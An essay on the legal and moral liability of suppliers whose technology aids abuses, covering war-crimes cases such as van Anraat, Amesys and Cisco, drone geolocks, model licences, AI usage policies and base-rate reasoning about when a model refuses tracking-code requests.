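Between 1985 and 1988 the Dutch businessman Frans van Anraat sold Iraq more than 1,100 tons of thiodiglycol, an industrial chemical that is also an ingredient of mustard gas. Saddam Hussein's forces used the gas on Iranians and on Kurdish villages in northern Iraq.

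According to the International Crimes Database's summary of the appeal in *Public Prosecutor v. Frans Cornelis Adrianus van Anraat*, the judges found that van Anraat knew that his chemical went into mustard gas, that Iraq was in a long war, and that it had already used the gas. They concluded that he therefore knew Iraq would use it again in the ordinary course of events, which was enough for complicity in war crimes. The appeal court raised his 2005 sentence from 15 years to 17. The Dutch Supreme Court took off six months because the proceedings had lasted too long, according to NJCM's *Supreme Court of The Netherlands*.

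Both courts acquitted him of complicity in genocide. According to the International Crimes Database, the prosecution did not prove at trial that he knew the chemical would be used to destroy the Kurdish population. The appeal court considered two tests. Some international rulings require an accomplice to know of the killers' genocidal intent, while Dutch law generally requires only that he knowingly accepted a reasonable chance of the result. The judges found that the evidence did not meet even the less demanding Dutch test, so they did not choose between the two.

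Van Anraat was therefore guilty of complicity in war crimes but not in genocide for the same shipments, because he knew about the poison gas but may not have known about the genocidal plan. A supplier can know that a customer is brutal without knowing what the customer intends. However, international tribunals don't require a supplier to know exactly which crime will follow if he realises that one of several probably will.

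Dutch courts have applied the easier test to arms as well. The UCall Blog discusses Guus Kouwenhoven, a businessman who imported weapons for the forces of Charles Taylor, then president of Liberia. The court held that, because he knew how violent those forces were, he had consciously accepted the risk of war crimes. The same reasoning could apply to a technology company that consciously accepts such a risk when it supplies a customer.

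### Twitter and Amesys

In *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), the US Supreme Court considered a case against companies that clearly had some knowledge of harmful use. The family of a man killed in an Islamic State attack on an Istanbul nightclub sued Twitter, Facebook and Google under a terrorism statute that covers anyone "knowingly providing substantial assistance". The family said the companies had known for years that Islamic State used their platforms to recruit and raise money, and had done too little to stop it.

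The Court rejected the claim unanimously. The companies had treated Islamic State like any other user, their recommendation systems worked the same way for everyone, and the family did not allege that the group had planned this attack on the platforms. The Court distinguished failing to remove bad users from helping them commit a particular crime. It left room for liability when a supplier of routine services acts in an unusual way, citing a drug company that had mailed a doctor far more morphine than any normal practice could use. The order for 60 laptops from a charity with 15 volunteers is also larger than the buyer would normally need.

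The French case against Amesys concerns a product made for surveillance, which the company agreed in 2007 to supply to Muammar Gaddafi's government in Libya. Two human rights groups filed a criminal complaint in 2011, alleging that the regime used the equipment to intercept internet messages and find opponents, whom it then tortured. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre reports that Amesys confirms the agreement but says the equipment could not monitor telephone lines, which doesn't answer the allegation about internet messages.

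Dozens of documents from Gaddafi's security services, which came to light in 2016, reportedly show extensive use of Amesys's technology to track, arrest and torture opponents, according to TRIAL International's *Amesys and two of its executives*. Such files can prove how a customer used a system, but proving what the supplier knew usually takes the supplier's own contracts, emails and training records. Investigating judges indicted Amesys and four executives in 2021 for complicity in torture. In November 2022 the Paris Court of Appeal confirmed the indictments of the company and its executives but cancelled those of two employees, according to FIDH's *France* (2022). An indictment in France is not a finding of guilt, so the ruling doesn't yet support the view of FIDH, one of the groups behind the complaint, that surveillance companies can no longer plead ignorance.

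### Cisco and the Golden Shield

The allegations against the American network company Cisco were unusually detailed. In 2011 members of Falun Gong, a spiritual movement banned in China, sued Cisco, alleging that it had helped design the "Golden Shield" surveillance system and that the police had used the system to identify, detain and torture them. According to the complaint, Chinese officials told bidders that they cared mainly about whether the technology could eliminate Falun Gong. Cisco's presentations allegedly listed the campaign against the movement as a purpose of the project, using the Communist Party's term for violent persecution. Shareholders had raised concerns about abuses in seven resolutions between 2002 and 2010.

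*Supreme Court kills suit claiming Cisco’s technology helped China persecute Falun Gong* (Sherman, 2026) reports that the Associated Press reviewed a 2008 presentation in which Cisco claimed its products could identify over 90% of Falun Gong material on the web. Cisco has denied customising its products for repression.

The Ninth Circuit let the suit proceed in 2023, but the Supreme Court ended it on 23 June 2026 by six votes to three. Justice Amy Coney Barrett's majority opinion in *Cisco Systems, Inc., et al. v. Doe et al* (2026) concerns who may sue. The plaintiffs relied on the Alien Tort Statute, a 1789 law that opens federal courts to some claims by foreigners. Barrett held that courts may not use it to create new rights to sue over violations of international law, because that power belongs to Congress and such suits affect foreign policy. Since the plaintiffs had no right to sue over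 the torture itself, they could not sue anyone for helping with it.

One plaintiff, an American citizen, had also sued two executives under the Torture Victim Protection Act, which allows claims against a person who "subjects" someone to torture. The Court held that that wording doesn't cover accomplices, and two of the three dissenters agreed.

The majority did not decide what Cisco knew. The case never reached trial, so the allegations remain untested after 15 years. David Scheffer, a former American ambassador for war crimes who supported the plaintiffs in a brief, criticised the outcome in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Supreme Court’s Cisco Ruling Clears the Way for U.S. Tech* (2026). *Supreme Court All But Ends Corporate Liability for Aiding-and-Abetting Human Rights Abuses* (2026), on the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, gives the companies' view that these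 suits were expensive and could last for years whatever their merits. The ruling closes a route to compensation in American courts but does not affect criminal prosecutions in France or the Netherlands.

### Standard products and custom work

Cisco argued that its tools had lawful uses, much as Tesch's lawyer had argued about the gas. The Ninth Circuit did not accept this defence. It quoted the tribunal that convicted Charles Taylor over atrocities in Sierra Leone, which had said that "perfectly innocuous items, such as satellite phones" could assist crimes. Taylor had given rebel forces weapons, phones, a long-range radio and people to operate it.

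Custom work is more incriminating because a supplier has to learn what the customer wants before building it, and because a system built for an abuse usually helps more than an off-the-shelf one. The Ninth Circuit thought the allegation that Cisco had tailored its software and training to the persecution would probably have satisfied even the purpose test.

Custom work is evidence that a maker knew about abuse only if the work serves that abuse. An integrator that retrains a person detector for desert terrain learns where its customer operates, but not whether the customer will misuse the detector. If a customer whose police are known to be rounding up a religious minority asks for a detector that picks out that minority's clothing, the request has few innocent explanations. Most real work falls between these examples. An integrator that connects a detector to a dispatch desk, for instance,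 knows what the system does but may not know how officers treat the people they find.

### Four arguments for the supplier

The law sets only a minimum standard, and many engineers who would never end up in court still wonder whether they should do the work. Four arguments come up repeatedly about whether they should.

The most familiar defense is that tools are neutral. A detector marks people for rescuers and gunmen alike, and its maker can't answer for everyone who downloads it. This defense is reasonable for someone who publishes a general method. It is much less convincing once the maker deals with a particular customer, because a maker who supplies someone with an announced plan to misuse the tool has chosen to supply that person. Makers also choose what a tool is good at through its training images, labels and screens.

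Suppliers also argue that if they refuse, someone else will take the contract. Tesch's lawyer said this when pleading for a lighter sentence. Dawn reported in 2005 that the judge at van Anraat's trial rejected the argument outright. Under Dutch law, it is enough that the help made the crime easier. The claim is also often false. According to the appeal judgment quoted in the European Court of Human Rights' *Van Anraat v. the Netherlands* (2010), other suppliers had stopped by 1984, leaving Iraq completely dependent on van Anraat.

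The claim that someone else would do the work anyway has some moral force when it is true. The philosopher Bernard Williams imagined George, a chemist who opposes chemical weapons and is offered a job developing them. If he declines, a more zealous chemist will take it. Williams thought that a theory that tells George to accept simply because the results will be better ignores the difference between what George does and what he fails to prevent. One can reply that the people the weapons kill would care more about the results than about George's integrity. But that reply supports taking the job only if George would slow the work down, and most people who offer this excuse do not plan to slow it down.

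A third defence is that the harm depends on another person's free choice. The officer who orders the torture is more to blame than the programmer, and Dutch law accordingly cuts an accomplice's maximum sentence by a third. But the programmer can still be to blame. Complicity law exists because people who freely commit crimes often need help, and holding the officer fully responsible does not rule out blaming those who helped. The defence is stronger when the choice was hard to foresee.

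A large system has many contributors, and removing any one of them might change nothing. Derek Parfit imagined a thousand torturers who each press a button that adds an unnoticeable amount of pain to each of a thousand victims. Together, the presses cause agony. Parfit concluded that an act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together cause harm. With software, the same set of acts may also save lives. A person who fixes a bug in an open-source detector contributes to every rescue and every strike that uses it, so Parfit's argument is a clearer case against contributors to the Golden Shield than against contributors to a public code library.

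### Joseph Redmon and the case for staying

Joseph Redmon led the development of YOLO ("You Only Look Once"), a fast object detector first released in 2015 that researchers have since trained to find lost people in aerial photographs. A 2018 paper on its third version ended with an uneasy joke about how the military might use such detectors, and a footnote acknowledged funding from the US Office of Naval Research. In February 2020, Redmon announced on Twitter that he had stopped doing computer vision research because of its military applications and privacy risks.

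Other developers published a fourth version of YOLO within about two months of Redmon's departure, and more followed. Judged only by its results, his decision could seem pointless, although nobody can tell what he would have built. He could still stop adding to YOLO even though he could not withdraw the earlier versions, and the reasons he gave were about the effects of his own work. His example is also a warning to researchers who plan to act once harm appears, because by then they may have given away most of their control.

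Others think leaving is the wrong response, at least in a democracy. In October 2018, months after Google's employees forced it out of Project Maven, Microsoft's president Brad Smith wrote that people who defend the country should have its best technology. He argued that a company that withdraws loses its say in how armed forces use AI, and he offered employees who objected a chance to move to other work. The war in Ukraine has since strengthened this position, because soldiers defending a town need to find the people attacking it, and an engineer's refusal to help them is also a moral choice.

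A just cause does not make every operation lawful, and a company's influence is hard for outsiders to see. The argument for staying is most persuasive when the supplier can name something it has changed or refused. Redmon and Smith may disagree less than they seem to, since a person can support an army's right to these tools without wanting to build them.

### A researcher, a firm and a provider

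Suppose a university researcher publishes a rescue detector with open weights. She knows that armies might use it, as almost anyone in her field does by now, but she doesn't know of a particular crime. None of the courts above has convicted anyone on so little knowledge. A critic could still fairly object on moral grounds that she should have considered the risk before publishing.

Her position would change if an officer asked her to help make the detector work over villages, and newspapers had reported that his unit was shooting villagers. If she retrained it for him, she would be giving a known customer special help despite a known risk, and a Dutch court could find that she had accepted that risk. If she refused, the officer might still use the public version, but she would have given him no more help than she had already given everyone.

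A firm that adapts the detector for a border agency has actual knowledge of the use from the first meeting. The agency wants to find and arrest people who cross illegally, which is normally lawful. To count as an accomplice, the firm would have to know about an abuse, and whether there is one depends largely on where the people go after arrest. If the agency holds them in a supervised centre and hears their asylum claims, the firm has not knowingly assisted a crime, though many people may dislike the work.

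If the firm instead builds a feed that sends boat positions to a coast guard whose prisoners are known to face torture, it has reason to worry about liability. UN investigators' findings are public, and the Ninth Circuit held that knowledge may be imputed to a defendant when abuses are widely reported. The firm could answer that the feed also saves people from drowning, which bears on its purpose and its moral position. No case described here settles how a court would weigh that. TRIAL International's *Fabrice Leggeri* reports on a related case in which a French judge is investigating whether the former head of Frontex was complicit in crimes against humanity. The accusation, which is unproven, is that he encouraged staff to help the Libyan and Greek authorities intercept migrant boats.

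The last case is a provider that hosts a model and learns from a news article that a customer is allegedly using it to choose targets unlawfully. If the provider knew nothing before then, the article can't make its earlier service knowing help. But the provider is still hosting the model, and it now knows of a specific allegation about a customer it can identify, though the allegation may rest on anonymous sources and be wrong.

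The provider's grade of knowledge depends largely on what it does next. It can investigate, as Microsoft did after press reports about an Israeli intelligence unit. If an honest search finds nothing, the provider has a good claim not to have known. If it tells staff not to look at the account, it moves towards wilful blindness, and if it believes the report and renews the contract anyway, it has something close to actual knowledge. An American court might still find no liability, since the companies in the Twitter case were not held liable despite years of warnings. But those companies were accused of failing to remove users among billions, while this provider has a contract with one named customer and may have engineers helping that customer.

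## Limiting use in advance through design, licences and terms

Before releasing a product, a provider can leave out a function, attach conditions to the licence, or set rules that customers must accept. A provider that first learns of misuse from the news can only react to it. The same limits apply to rescuers, so each one has to hinder misusers more than it hinders rescuers.

### Design limits on a rescue detector

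A developer could try to make a rescue detector less useful for attacks by coarsening its output, so that the program reports a 100-metre square instead of exact coordinates. A ground team can work with a square, but it would have to search 10,000 square metres, 25 times the area of the 20-metre box that Pyrrö and his colleagues accept as a correct detection. A helicopter crew lowering a winch needs the exact spot. A border patrol could use the square as it is, and an integrator could easily undo the limit. Analysts have to see each photograph to dismiss false alarms, and anyone who has the photograph and the drone's flight log can work out the exact position.

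An aerial search team loses nothing if its software leaves out identity matching, because its photographs don't show faces clearly anyway. For the same reason, leaving it out prevents very little misuse. If a drone flies low enough to capture faces, an integrator can send the pictures to another company's face search. Leaving out identity matching matters far more in registers of people who receive aid.

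The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which can work in war zones only if all sides tolerate it, adopted a policy on biometric data in August 2019. The policy allows biometrics for a few purposes, such as identifying the dead and tracing people separated from their families. The ICRC ruled out a central biometric database for handing out aid. Staff may instead store a person's fingerprint on a card that the person keeps, and a reader at the distribution point checks the person's finger against it. The ICRC keeps no copy, so it has nothing to hand over if a government demands the fingerprints of everyone who collected food. The Rohingya refugees lacked this protection because their biometric data was in a register that Bangladesh could pass on.

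Because the card works without a central database, the ICRC cannot compare a new arrival with everyone it has already registered, so one person could collect two cards under two names. Soldiers could still take cards from people at a checkpoint, but only one at a time, and anyone who wanted a full register would have to collect the fingerprints again. The ICRC also cannot avoid keeping records when it traces missing people, because it needs them to match relatives' enquiries. In January 2022 it disclosed that hackers had broken into servers holding data on more than 515,000 people, many of them missing people and their families.

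Deleting search photographs protects people in a similar way, since police can't search them afterwards, but it can also end a search too early. A better detector than Manzini and Murphy's might still find a trace of Patricia Wu-Murad in the photographs from her search. A team could delete its photographs once it has found the person and restrict access to those from unsolved searches. This guards against reuse by later owners and curious agencies, but not by an operator who planned it from the start and copied the files first.

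A developer also has to decide where the model runs. If it runs on the search team's laptop, as SARUAV does, the developer cannot archive the photographs, but the team has to accept a smaller model or a slower search. Soldiers also want software that works offline, because enemies jam their signals. An integrator who wants a central archive can add a network link.

If the model runs on the maker's server instead, the integrator never has the weights and cannot stop the maker from closing its account. But hosting makes the model harder for rescuers to use where the signal is poor. At 5 megabytes each, the 782 photographs from the Bieszczady search would take about an hour and three quarters to upload at 5 megabits a second, and many valleys have no connection at all. Hosting is the strongest of these limits when a model has no good substitute. Person detection models have many substitutes,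 so an integrator that loses its account can download another the same afternoon.

### DJI's geographic locks

Drone makers have also tried to limit where their products work. In 2013, when there were few drone rules, DJI introduced a system to keep pilots from straying into restricted airspace around airports, prisons and government buildings. According to Fortune (2015), the drone compared its satellite position with a map of no-fly zones, warned the pilot, and would not fly into a restricted area. After DJI announced a lock around Washington, D.C., the security specialist Bruce Schneier (2015), in *Programming No-Fly Zones into Drones*, compared it to digital rights management, the copy protection on films and music, and predicted that it would fail in the same ways.

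DJI made a much more ambitious use of the system when it added locks in Iraq and Syria after Islamic State began arming its drones. IBTimes UK dates the locks to 25–27 February 2017, during an offensive against the group in Mosul. Engadget's *DJI grounded its drones in Iraq and Syria to lock out extremists* (2017) describes zones over large parts of both countries, while iHLS's *The Cost of Limiting Drone’s Traveling Abilities* reports that they covered nearly all of both. The zones included civilian areas as well as air bases. The software restricted drones by location, regardless of who was flying them, so the locks would also have applied to an aid worker photographing damaged houses.

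The bomber was probably better able to bypass the lock. DRONELIFE (2017) reported that people did not consider it hard to bypass, which is unsurprising because the user had both the map and the receiver that reports the drone's position. A lock like this works well on a hobbyist who doesn't know that an airport is nearby, but an armed group with a technician has good reason to spend a day bypassing it.

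DJI has since given up most of the locks in the West. DJI (2025) announced that from 13 January 2025 its American apps would show the old no-fly zones as "Enhanced Warning Zones", where pilots get an alert but keep control. The company had begun the same change in Britain, Belgium, Germany, France and other European countries a year earlier. It argued that regulators hold the operator responsible and had never made such locks compulsory, and that most countries now had their own maps and ways to identify a drone in flight.

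Rescuers complained that the locks delayed them. A pilot could get instant approval from the American aviation authority's automated system but then also had to apply to DJI and wait for an employee to review the request. DJI called such delays "simply unacceptable" for public safety agencies doing lifesaving work. The manual review was more of a problem than the lock itself. DJI could have approved known rescue teams in advance, since it already limited flights in some areas to verified accounts.

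DJI also maintains that the system was always educational and never a means of enforcement. That description fits the system's use around airports reasonably well, but it is hard to reconcile with software that blocked flights over most of a war zone. The company says that risk did not rise in Europe after the change there, but it gave no figures for how many flights the old locks had stopped, so outsiders cannot tell how much protection the change removed.

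The ICRC's card protects people more reliably than DJI's map because nobody can recover data that was never collected, whatever their skill or authority, whereas someone who holds a device can usually switch a disabled function back on. However, the card protects people only from the misuse of a register, not from drones.

### Licences for models that anyone can download

A developer who publishes a model's weights can no longer stop misuse by closing a user's account, but can still attach conditions to the download. Responsible AI Licences (RAIL) let anyone use, change and share a model, but forbid a list of uses. BigScience, an international group of researchers, released the language model BLOOM under one in July 2022, and the image generator Stable Diffusion followed in August. Anyone who passes on the model or an altered version must impose the same restrictions on the next user, which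 is meant to extend the conditions to people who never deal with the developer.

The Stable Diffusion licence forbids producing information for law enforcement, immigration or asylum processes. If a rescue detector carried this licence, a border patrol could not lawfully use it to make arrests. But a cautious lawyer might also advise a county sheriff's search and rescue volunteers to avoid it, because the sheriff is responsible for search and rescue in much of the United States. The licence's list of forbidden uses has no separate entry for weapons or military use. The licensor also reserves a right to restrict misuse remotely, but this would have little effect on a copy running on an offline laptop.

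Many programmers object to such licences on principle. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the most widely used definition of open-source software, does not recognise licences that exclude a field of activity. Its supporters argue that shared software depends on people being able to combine components without checking each one for its own list of banned uses. That checking would burden a small rescue charity more than a defence contractor with a legal department. But a researcher like Joseph Redmon has few other ways to publish a method while ruling out some uses in terms a court might enforce.

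Meta's Llama language models provide the best-known test of such terms. Meta offered the first version to approved researchers in February 2023, and within about a week someone had leaked the weights online. The terms for Llama 2, which Meta released publicly that July, forbade military use, warfare and espionage. On 1 November 2024 Reuters reported that Chinese researchers, some of them at an institute under the People's Liberation Army, had adapted an early Llama model with 13 billion parameters into ChatBIT, a tool for military intelligence and planning. It was not clear from their paper whether anyone had put ChatBIT into service. Meta replied that any use by the Chinese army was unauthorised and broke its policy.

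Meta could do little more than that. Its terms allow it to end a licence and require the user to delete the model, but it had no way to inspect computers in a Chinese military institute. It also seems to have had no monitoring of its own, since the breach came to light because the researchers published a paper and might otherwise never have been discovered.

Three days after the Reuters report, Meta announced that American defence and national security agencies could use Llama, along with contractors such as Lockheed Martin, Palantir and Anduril. It later extended the permission to allied governments. The terms had previously barred every army from using the same weights. Meta argued that the success of American open models was in the interest of the United States and other democracies. A more practical argument for the change is that the old ban had probably restrained American contractors,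 whose lawyers read licences, more than it had restrained the Chinese army. But anyone who had built on Llama because of the ban learned that Meta could lift it with an announcement.

A licence on publicly released model weights still has some force against an identifiable integrator with assets and customers in countries with working courts. A bank or large contractor may refuse to buy a product that breaches the licence of the model it is built on, and a website hosting copies of the model may remove them if the licensor complains. A firm that has accepted a list of forbidden uses will also find it harder to argue later that nobody warned it.

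Licence restrictions are harder to enforce than their wording suggests. Lawyers disagree about whether copyright protects a model's weights, since a training program, not a person, sets the numbers. If it doesn't, the developer has to rely on contract, which may not bind someone who got a copy from a third party without accepting any terms. Even with a valid copyright, the developer could not get a court order to stop the US armed forces from using the model, because federal law only lets the owner sue the government for money. The developer would also have to find out about the use first, and a list of coordinates doesn't show which detector produced it.

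### The rules in force at Anthropic and OpenAI

The companies that host general models can change their rules for everyone at once, and they see at least some of what customers do. The current version of Anthropic's *Usage Policy* took effect on 12 November 2026, and OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) followed on 20 November. Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026) describes most of its changes as clarifications, but the company also added controls on physical actions and drew on weapons and surveillance misuse it had observed over the previous year.

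| Subject | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons | Bans software for operating weapons, "including targeting, fire control, or engagement", and bans arming drones | Bans "weapons development, procurement, or use" |
| Tracking | Bans tracking a person without consent, live or from stored data, and building tools for it | Bans monitoring or profiling people through private or sensitive information without authorisation |
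| Biometrics | Bans face recognition for tracking without consent, and inferring traits such as race or religion from biometric data | Bans face databases without consent, and real-time remote biometric identification in public places |
| Physical actions | A qualified person must be able to watch and stop a drone that a model steers near people | Has no separate rule for hardware; requires human review of high-stakes actions in listed areas |
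| Police and armed forces | Bans no industry as such; may agree different limits with some governments | Requires review and approval |

An integrator might ask a model for code that passes on the coordinates from a person detector. If the coordinates go to a strike unit, OpenAI and Anthropic both forbid the work, though Anthropic's wording is less open to dispute because it names targeting software. If they go to a border patrol, OpenAI requires approval. Anthropic's ban on building tools for tracking people without consent would probably cover this use, as would its ban on suggesting whom to arrest or detain.

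Even when the coordinates go to a mountain rescue team, the wording makes it harder than expected to tell whether the use is allowed, because a lost hiker has not consented to anything. A single flight that finds an unknown figure is arguably not "tracking" a person, and a sensible reader would not think either company meant to forbid it. A system that follows the hiker from one valley to the next is closer to what the wording literally bans.

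Anthropic's rules for physical systems apply when a model steers a drone, without human approval of its commands, in a place where people may be present. The drone must stop or hold a safe state whenever it loses its connection to Anthropic's services, so a drone searching a valley with a patchy signal might spend much of its time hovering. Limits on speed or operating area must work independently of the model, so customers in effect have to supply their own geographic lock. A team can avoid these requirements by having the model plan the route and a qualified person check it before take-off.

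Anthropic's terms are also difficult to apply to triage. They require a qualified person to review a model's ranking of casualties before anyone acts on it, which medics would want anyway. The customer must also tell each casualty that AI was involved in the decision, with no exception for emergencies, although many of the people a rescuer most needs to rank are unconscious. OpenAI requires human review of high-stakes medical actions but has no matching rule about telling the patient.

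Both companies can permit uses that their public terms forbid. Anthropic may adapt its limits to a government customer's mission and legal powers by contract, if it judges the safeguards adequate. OpenAI may grant exceptions to named partners. Under its published principles for doing so, it will not support mass domestic surveillance or the use of force without appropriate human judgement, but targeting is "not categorically disallowed". Targeting requires closer scrutiny, and people do not have to approve each action a system takes if they have made informed decisions about the kind of target, the area, the duration and the other constraints.

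OpenAI also declines to separate offensive from defensive operations, because the same operation can count as either depending on its purpose and context. This is a fair point, as the example of soldiers searching drone images for an advancing enemy shows. But it means that the short public ban on weapons use reveals little about what an approved army may do. OpenAI announced a Pentagon contract in February 2026, after Anthropic had failed to reach one that kept similar limits. The Intercept (2026) objected that the public would see no proof that the limits held.

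### The missing-persons exception

Anthropic once wrote an exception for a humanitarian task into its rules. Its *Acceptable Use Policy* (2023) barred businesses from any law enforcement application but let American police forces use its model for office work and for analysing data to find missing persons. Its *Usage Policy* (2024), in force from June of that year, dropped the restriction to American forces and added a mention of human trafficking cases. Police could also use the model for "other related applications". All these uses were allowed only if the work did not otherwise violate or impair people's liberty, civil liberties or human rights.

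The same section of the 2024 policy forbade customers to "target or track a person's physical location" without consent. Missing people can rarely give consent, so this ban covered almost every case that the exception for finding them allowed. The exception applied only to the ban on police use. Read strictly, the policy let police analyse data to find a missing person but not track that person's location. Most readers would let the specific exception override the general ban, as Anthropic presumably intended. A volunteer mountain rescue service is usually not a police force, so neither the ban on police use nor its exception applied to it, but the ban on tracking did.

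The larger difficulty is that permitted and forbidden tasks can be technically identical. Suppose a police analyst gives a model a name, a week of phone records, some card payments and a few camera sightings, and asks where the person is likely to be. The model puts the records in order, discards the ones that conflict, looks for habits and ranks the likely places. It would take the same steps for a man with dementia, a teenager who has run away, a witness hiding from a gang, or the organiser of a banned protest.

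The differences are whether the person wants to be found, who is asking, and what they will do with the answer. The phone records may not contain any of this. Whoever opens the file labels the person "missing", and a violent husband can report his wife missing and be believed. British police normally do not tell a family where a missing adult is without that adult's agreement, but this safeguard takes effect only after the person has been found, when the model is no longer involved.

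Trafficking makes the boundary even less clear. A victim and a trafficker may travel together and share a phone, so a search for one also locates the other. A search that begins as a rescue can properly end in an arrest, and many people would want it to. But the police then hold a record of everyone the victim called, including people who did nothing wrong. The condition about civil liberties was presumably written for this situation. A model cannot determine from the data alone whether a search impairs someone's liberty, because that depends on the legal authority behind the search and on what the police do next.

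The exception no longer appears in the text. Anthropic now lists several activities that its surveillance section does not prohibit, such as consensual tracking, anonymised analysis, journalism, and legal research by police and courts, but finding missing persons is not on the list. The blanket ban on police use is also gone. The old condition is now a separate rule that forbids any law enforcement application that violates or impairs people's liberty or rights.

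So a police force that wants help finding a missing child no longer needs an exception to a general ban, but the sentence that expressly allowed this work is also gone. The ban on tracking now extends to the "analysis of previously collected data", which describes most missing-person enquiries. It also lists monitoring in law enforcement investigations as an example, so, read literally, it forbids the search for the child.

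Anthropic probably does not read it that way. When it simplified its police clauses in 2025, it said that the old exceptions had been hard to follow and that the new wording did not change what was allowed. The permission may therefore survive as company practice or in a contract with a particular government, but rescuers and police officers who have only the public text cannot rely on it. Gizmodo's *Anthropic Wants to Be the One Good AI Company in Trump’s America* relayed a report that law enforcement agencies already felt stifled by the company's rules. The old exception was badly placed and its limits were vague, but it at least showed readers that the company had considered searches for missing people.

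### Naming the capability, the use or the customer

A rule that names a capability is the easiest to check, because a tester needs only the product. OpenAI's ban on real-time remote biometric identification in public places comes close to this type. A system that names people from a live street camera feed breaks the rule, whoever owns it. But the rule also prohibits good uses, such as searching for an abducted child in a railway station. Nobody seems to want a similar rule against person detection, which would stop rescues as well as surveillance.

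Most of Anthropic's rules restrict particular uses, and the company says it bans no industry as such. These rules match what people object to, since a drone search for a hiker differs from a drone search for a target in little except its use. Checking compliance requires seeing the next step in the pipeline, which is usually visible to an integrator but not to the provider. A customer who connects the parts himself doesn't have to tell the provider about the dispatch desk that receives the coordinates.

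Meta's permission for American agencies depends on who the customer is, and OpenAI's approval process works in much the same way. A provider can check a customer against company registers, payment details, contracts and official lists of restricted buyers. Such rules fail when an intermediary buys for someone else, like the distributor with 60 laptops, and when one organisation does both kinds of work. An American sheriff may use the same drone to search for a lost child and to serve warrants. A rule based on the customer must allow both jobs or neither, and once it allows an army or a police force, it does not limit what that customer does.

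The missing-persons exception specified a customer, a task, a purpose and a condition, but only the customer was easy to verify. The EU's AI Act shows how a law can make the purpose easier to check. It bans police from using real-time biometric identification in public places but lets member states allow it for a few aims, including the search for missing persons. Police normally need approval from a court or an independent authority first. In an emergency they may start without it, but they must apply within 24 hours, and if they are refused, they must stop and delete the results.

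A provider has no court to review searches, but it could ask a police customer for a case number, an end date and the name of the official who authorised the search. A dishonest force could invent all three, but its false statement would then be on file with a company outside its control, and an investigator could later compare it with what happened to the subject of the search.

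## Judging one request from inside a conversation

When a customer asks a hosted model for code or analysis, the model is usually the first to apply the provider's rules, and it has little information beyond the conversation. A case number or a contract with the police can help the model judge the request only if someone includes it in the conversation.

### What reaches the model

A model working on a drone project sees the user's question and any pasted code, error messages or sample photographs that come with it. If the user reaches it through another company's app, it also sees that company's standing instructions, which might say that the app serves mountain rescue teams. It has the earlier turns of the conversation and, in some products, notes from previous conversations. A model with tools can also open other files in the project, run the code or search the web.

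The code is often more informative than the question. A user may ask only why some coordinates are wrong, while the next function in the file sends a patrol car to them. A coding agent, a model that uses tools to work through a whole project, can therefore see much of what an integrator sees, as long as the rest of the system is in the folder it can access.

The model can't verify who is asking. A user may say she works for the Bieszczady rescue service, and a web search will confirm that the service exists but not that she works there. According to OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), a public description of how the company wants its models to behave, a model that receives requests from another company's software has no way to determine whether there is a separate end user, or what that person sees and does. A ChatGPT conversation can also grow too long to process, and some messages then drop out,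 so a purpose the user stated at the start may be missing by the time the model writes code.

The model also gets no information about what happens afterwards unless the user comes back and reports it. The same tracking code might help to save a hiker or arrest a refugee, and the conversation may end the same way in both cases.

### Suspicious details and rare misuse

Suppose that one in 10,000 requests for code that tracks people from a drone comes from someone who means harm. Half of those requests contain a suspicious detail, or cue, such as a wish that people on the ground should not notice the drone. So do 1% of the other requests, perhaps because some users study animals or search for poachers. In a million requests, the numbers are:

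- ill-meant requests: 100, of which 50 contain the cue
- other requests: 999,900, of which 9,999 contain the cue
- share of requests with the cue that are ill-meant: 50 / 10,049 ≈ 0.5%

The cue makes harm 50 times as likely, but about 199 of every 200 people whose requests contain it are innocent. A model that refused every request with the cue would stop at most 50 harmful requests and turn away about 10,000 others. It would also help with the 50 harmful requests that lack the cue. Most of a rescue detector's alarms are false because of the same base-rate effect, but here each false alarm means refusing a person who asked for help.

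A second cue can greatly raise the odds of harm if it is independent of the first. If it is 100 times more common among ill-meant requests, the odds rise from 50:9,999 after the first cue to 5,000:9,999, or a chance of about one in three. For example, if the second cue appears in half of the ill-meant requests and 0.5% of the others, 25 harmful requests and about 50 innocent ones contain both cues. Refusing only those would stop half as many harmful requests as refusing on the first cue alone, but would turn away about 1/200 as many innocent people.

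Independence between cues is hard to satisfy. A park ranger looking for poachers would probably want both a quiet drone and a night camera, so asking for the second adds little evidence of danger to the first. Anyone who multiplies the two cues together as if they were independent will be far too confident that the ranger is dangerous.

The starting figure of one in 10,000 is invented, and real figures are scarce. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) gives one for a different subject, reporting that requests that broke the company's election rules appeared in about 0.002% of 250,000 conversations from a single week, or one in 50,000. That would be only about five conversations, so the figure is imprecise.

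The rate also depends heavily on which group of conversations it covers. Conversations about elections or voting made up 0.51% of the total. If all the forbidden requests were among those, about one election conversation in 250 broke the rules. Requests for drone tracking code are also a narrow group, so one in 10,000 may be too low a rate for them. At one in 250, the first cue alone would raise the chance of harm to about 17%.

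Even with a correct probability, the decision depends on how large each harm is. At a 0.5% chance of bad intent, refusing is worthwhile only if helping one ill-intentioned person does more harm than turning away 199 honest ones. At a one-in-three chance, it only has to do more harm than turning away two. Helping someone kill could easily outweigh delaying 199 programming projects. But a refusal prevents harm only if the person can't get the code elsewhere. If nine out of ten ill-intentioned people could download something equivalent the same day, preventing one of them from getting the code would mean turning away about 2,000 honest people.

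### Why a stated rescue purpose proves little

A user who wants tracking code for a bad purpose has an obvious reason to say it is for rescue. If 80% of honest users and 80% of malicious users mention rescue, the statement doesn't change the chance of harm. If only 40% of malicious users mention it, the chance falls from one in 10,000 to one in 20,000, a small change compared with the effect of either cue.

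Most people who make these requests are honest, so a user who mentions rescue is very probably telling the truth. A model should not hold it against users if they give no reason, because they are nearly as likely to have a legitimate purpose, and programmers seldom explain why they want a function.

A user who describes the search area, the battery life and the person who checks each alert gives somewhat better evidence of a rescue purpose than one who only claims it, because those details are harder to invent. But rescue manuals are public, and a real volunteer typing in a hurry may give fewer details than a liar who has had time to prepare.

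A stated harmful purpose is much stronger evidence, since hardly any honest users would claim one. Some people who state one are joking or writing a novel, which is often clear from the rest of the conversation.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic tell their models

Under OpenAI's 2025 rules, the model's response depends mainly on what the user has revealed. If the purpose is unclear and no other rule forbids the request, the model should normally assume good intentions and help. If the user states an illicit purpose, the model should refuse, even if it would have given another person the same information.

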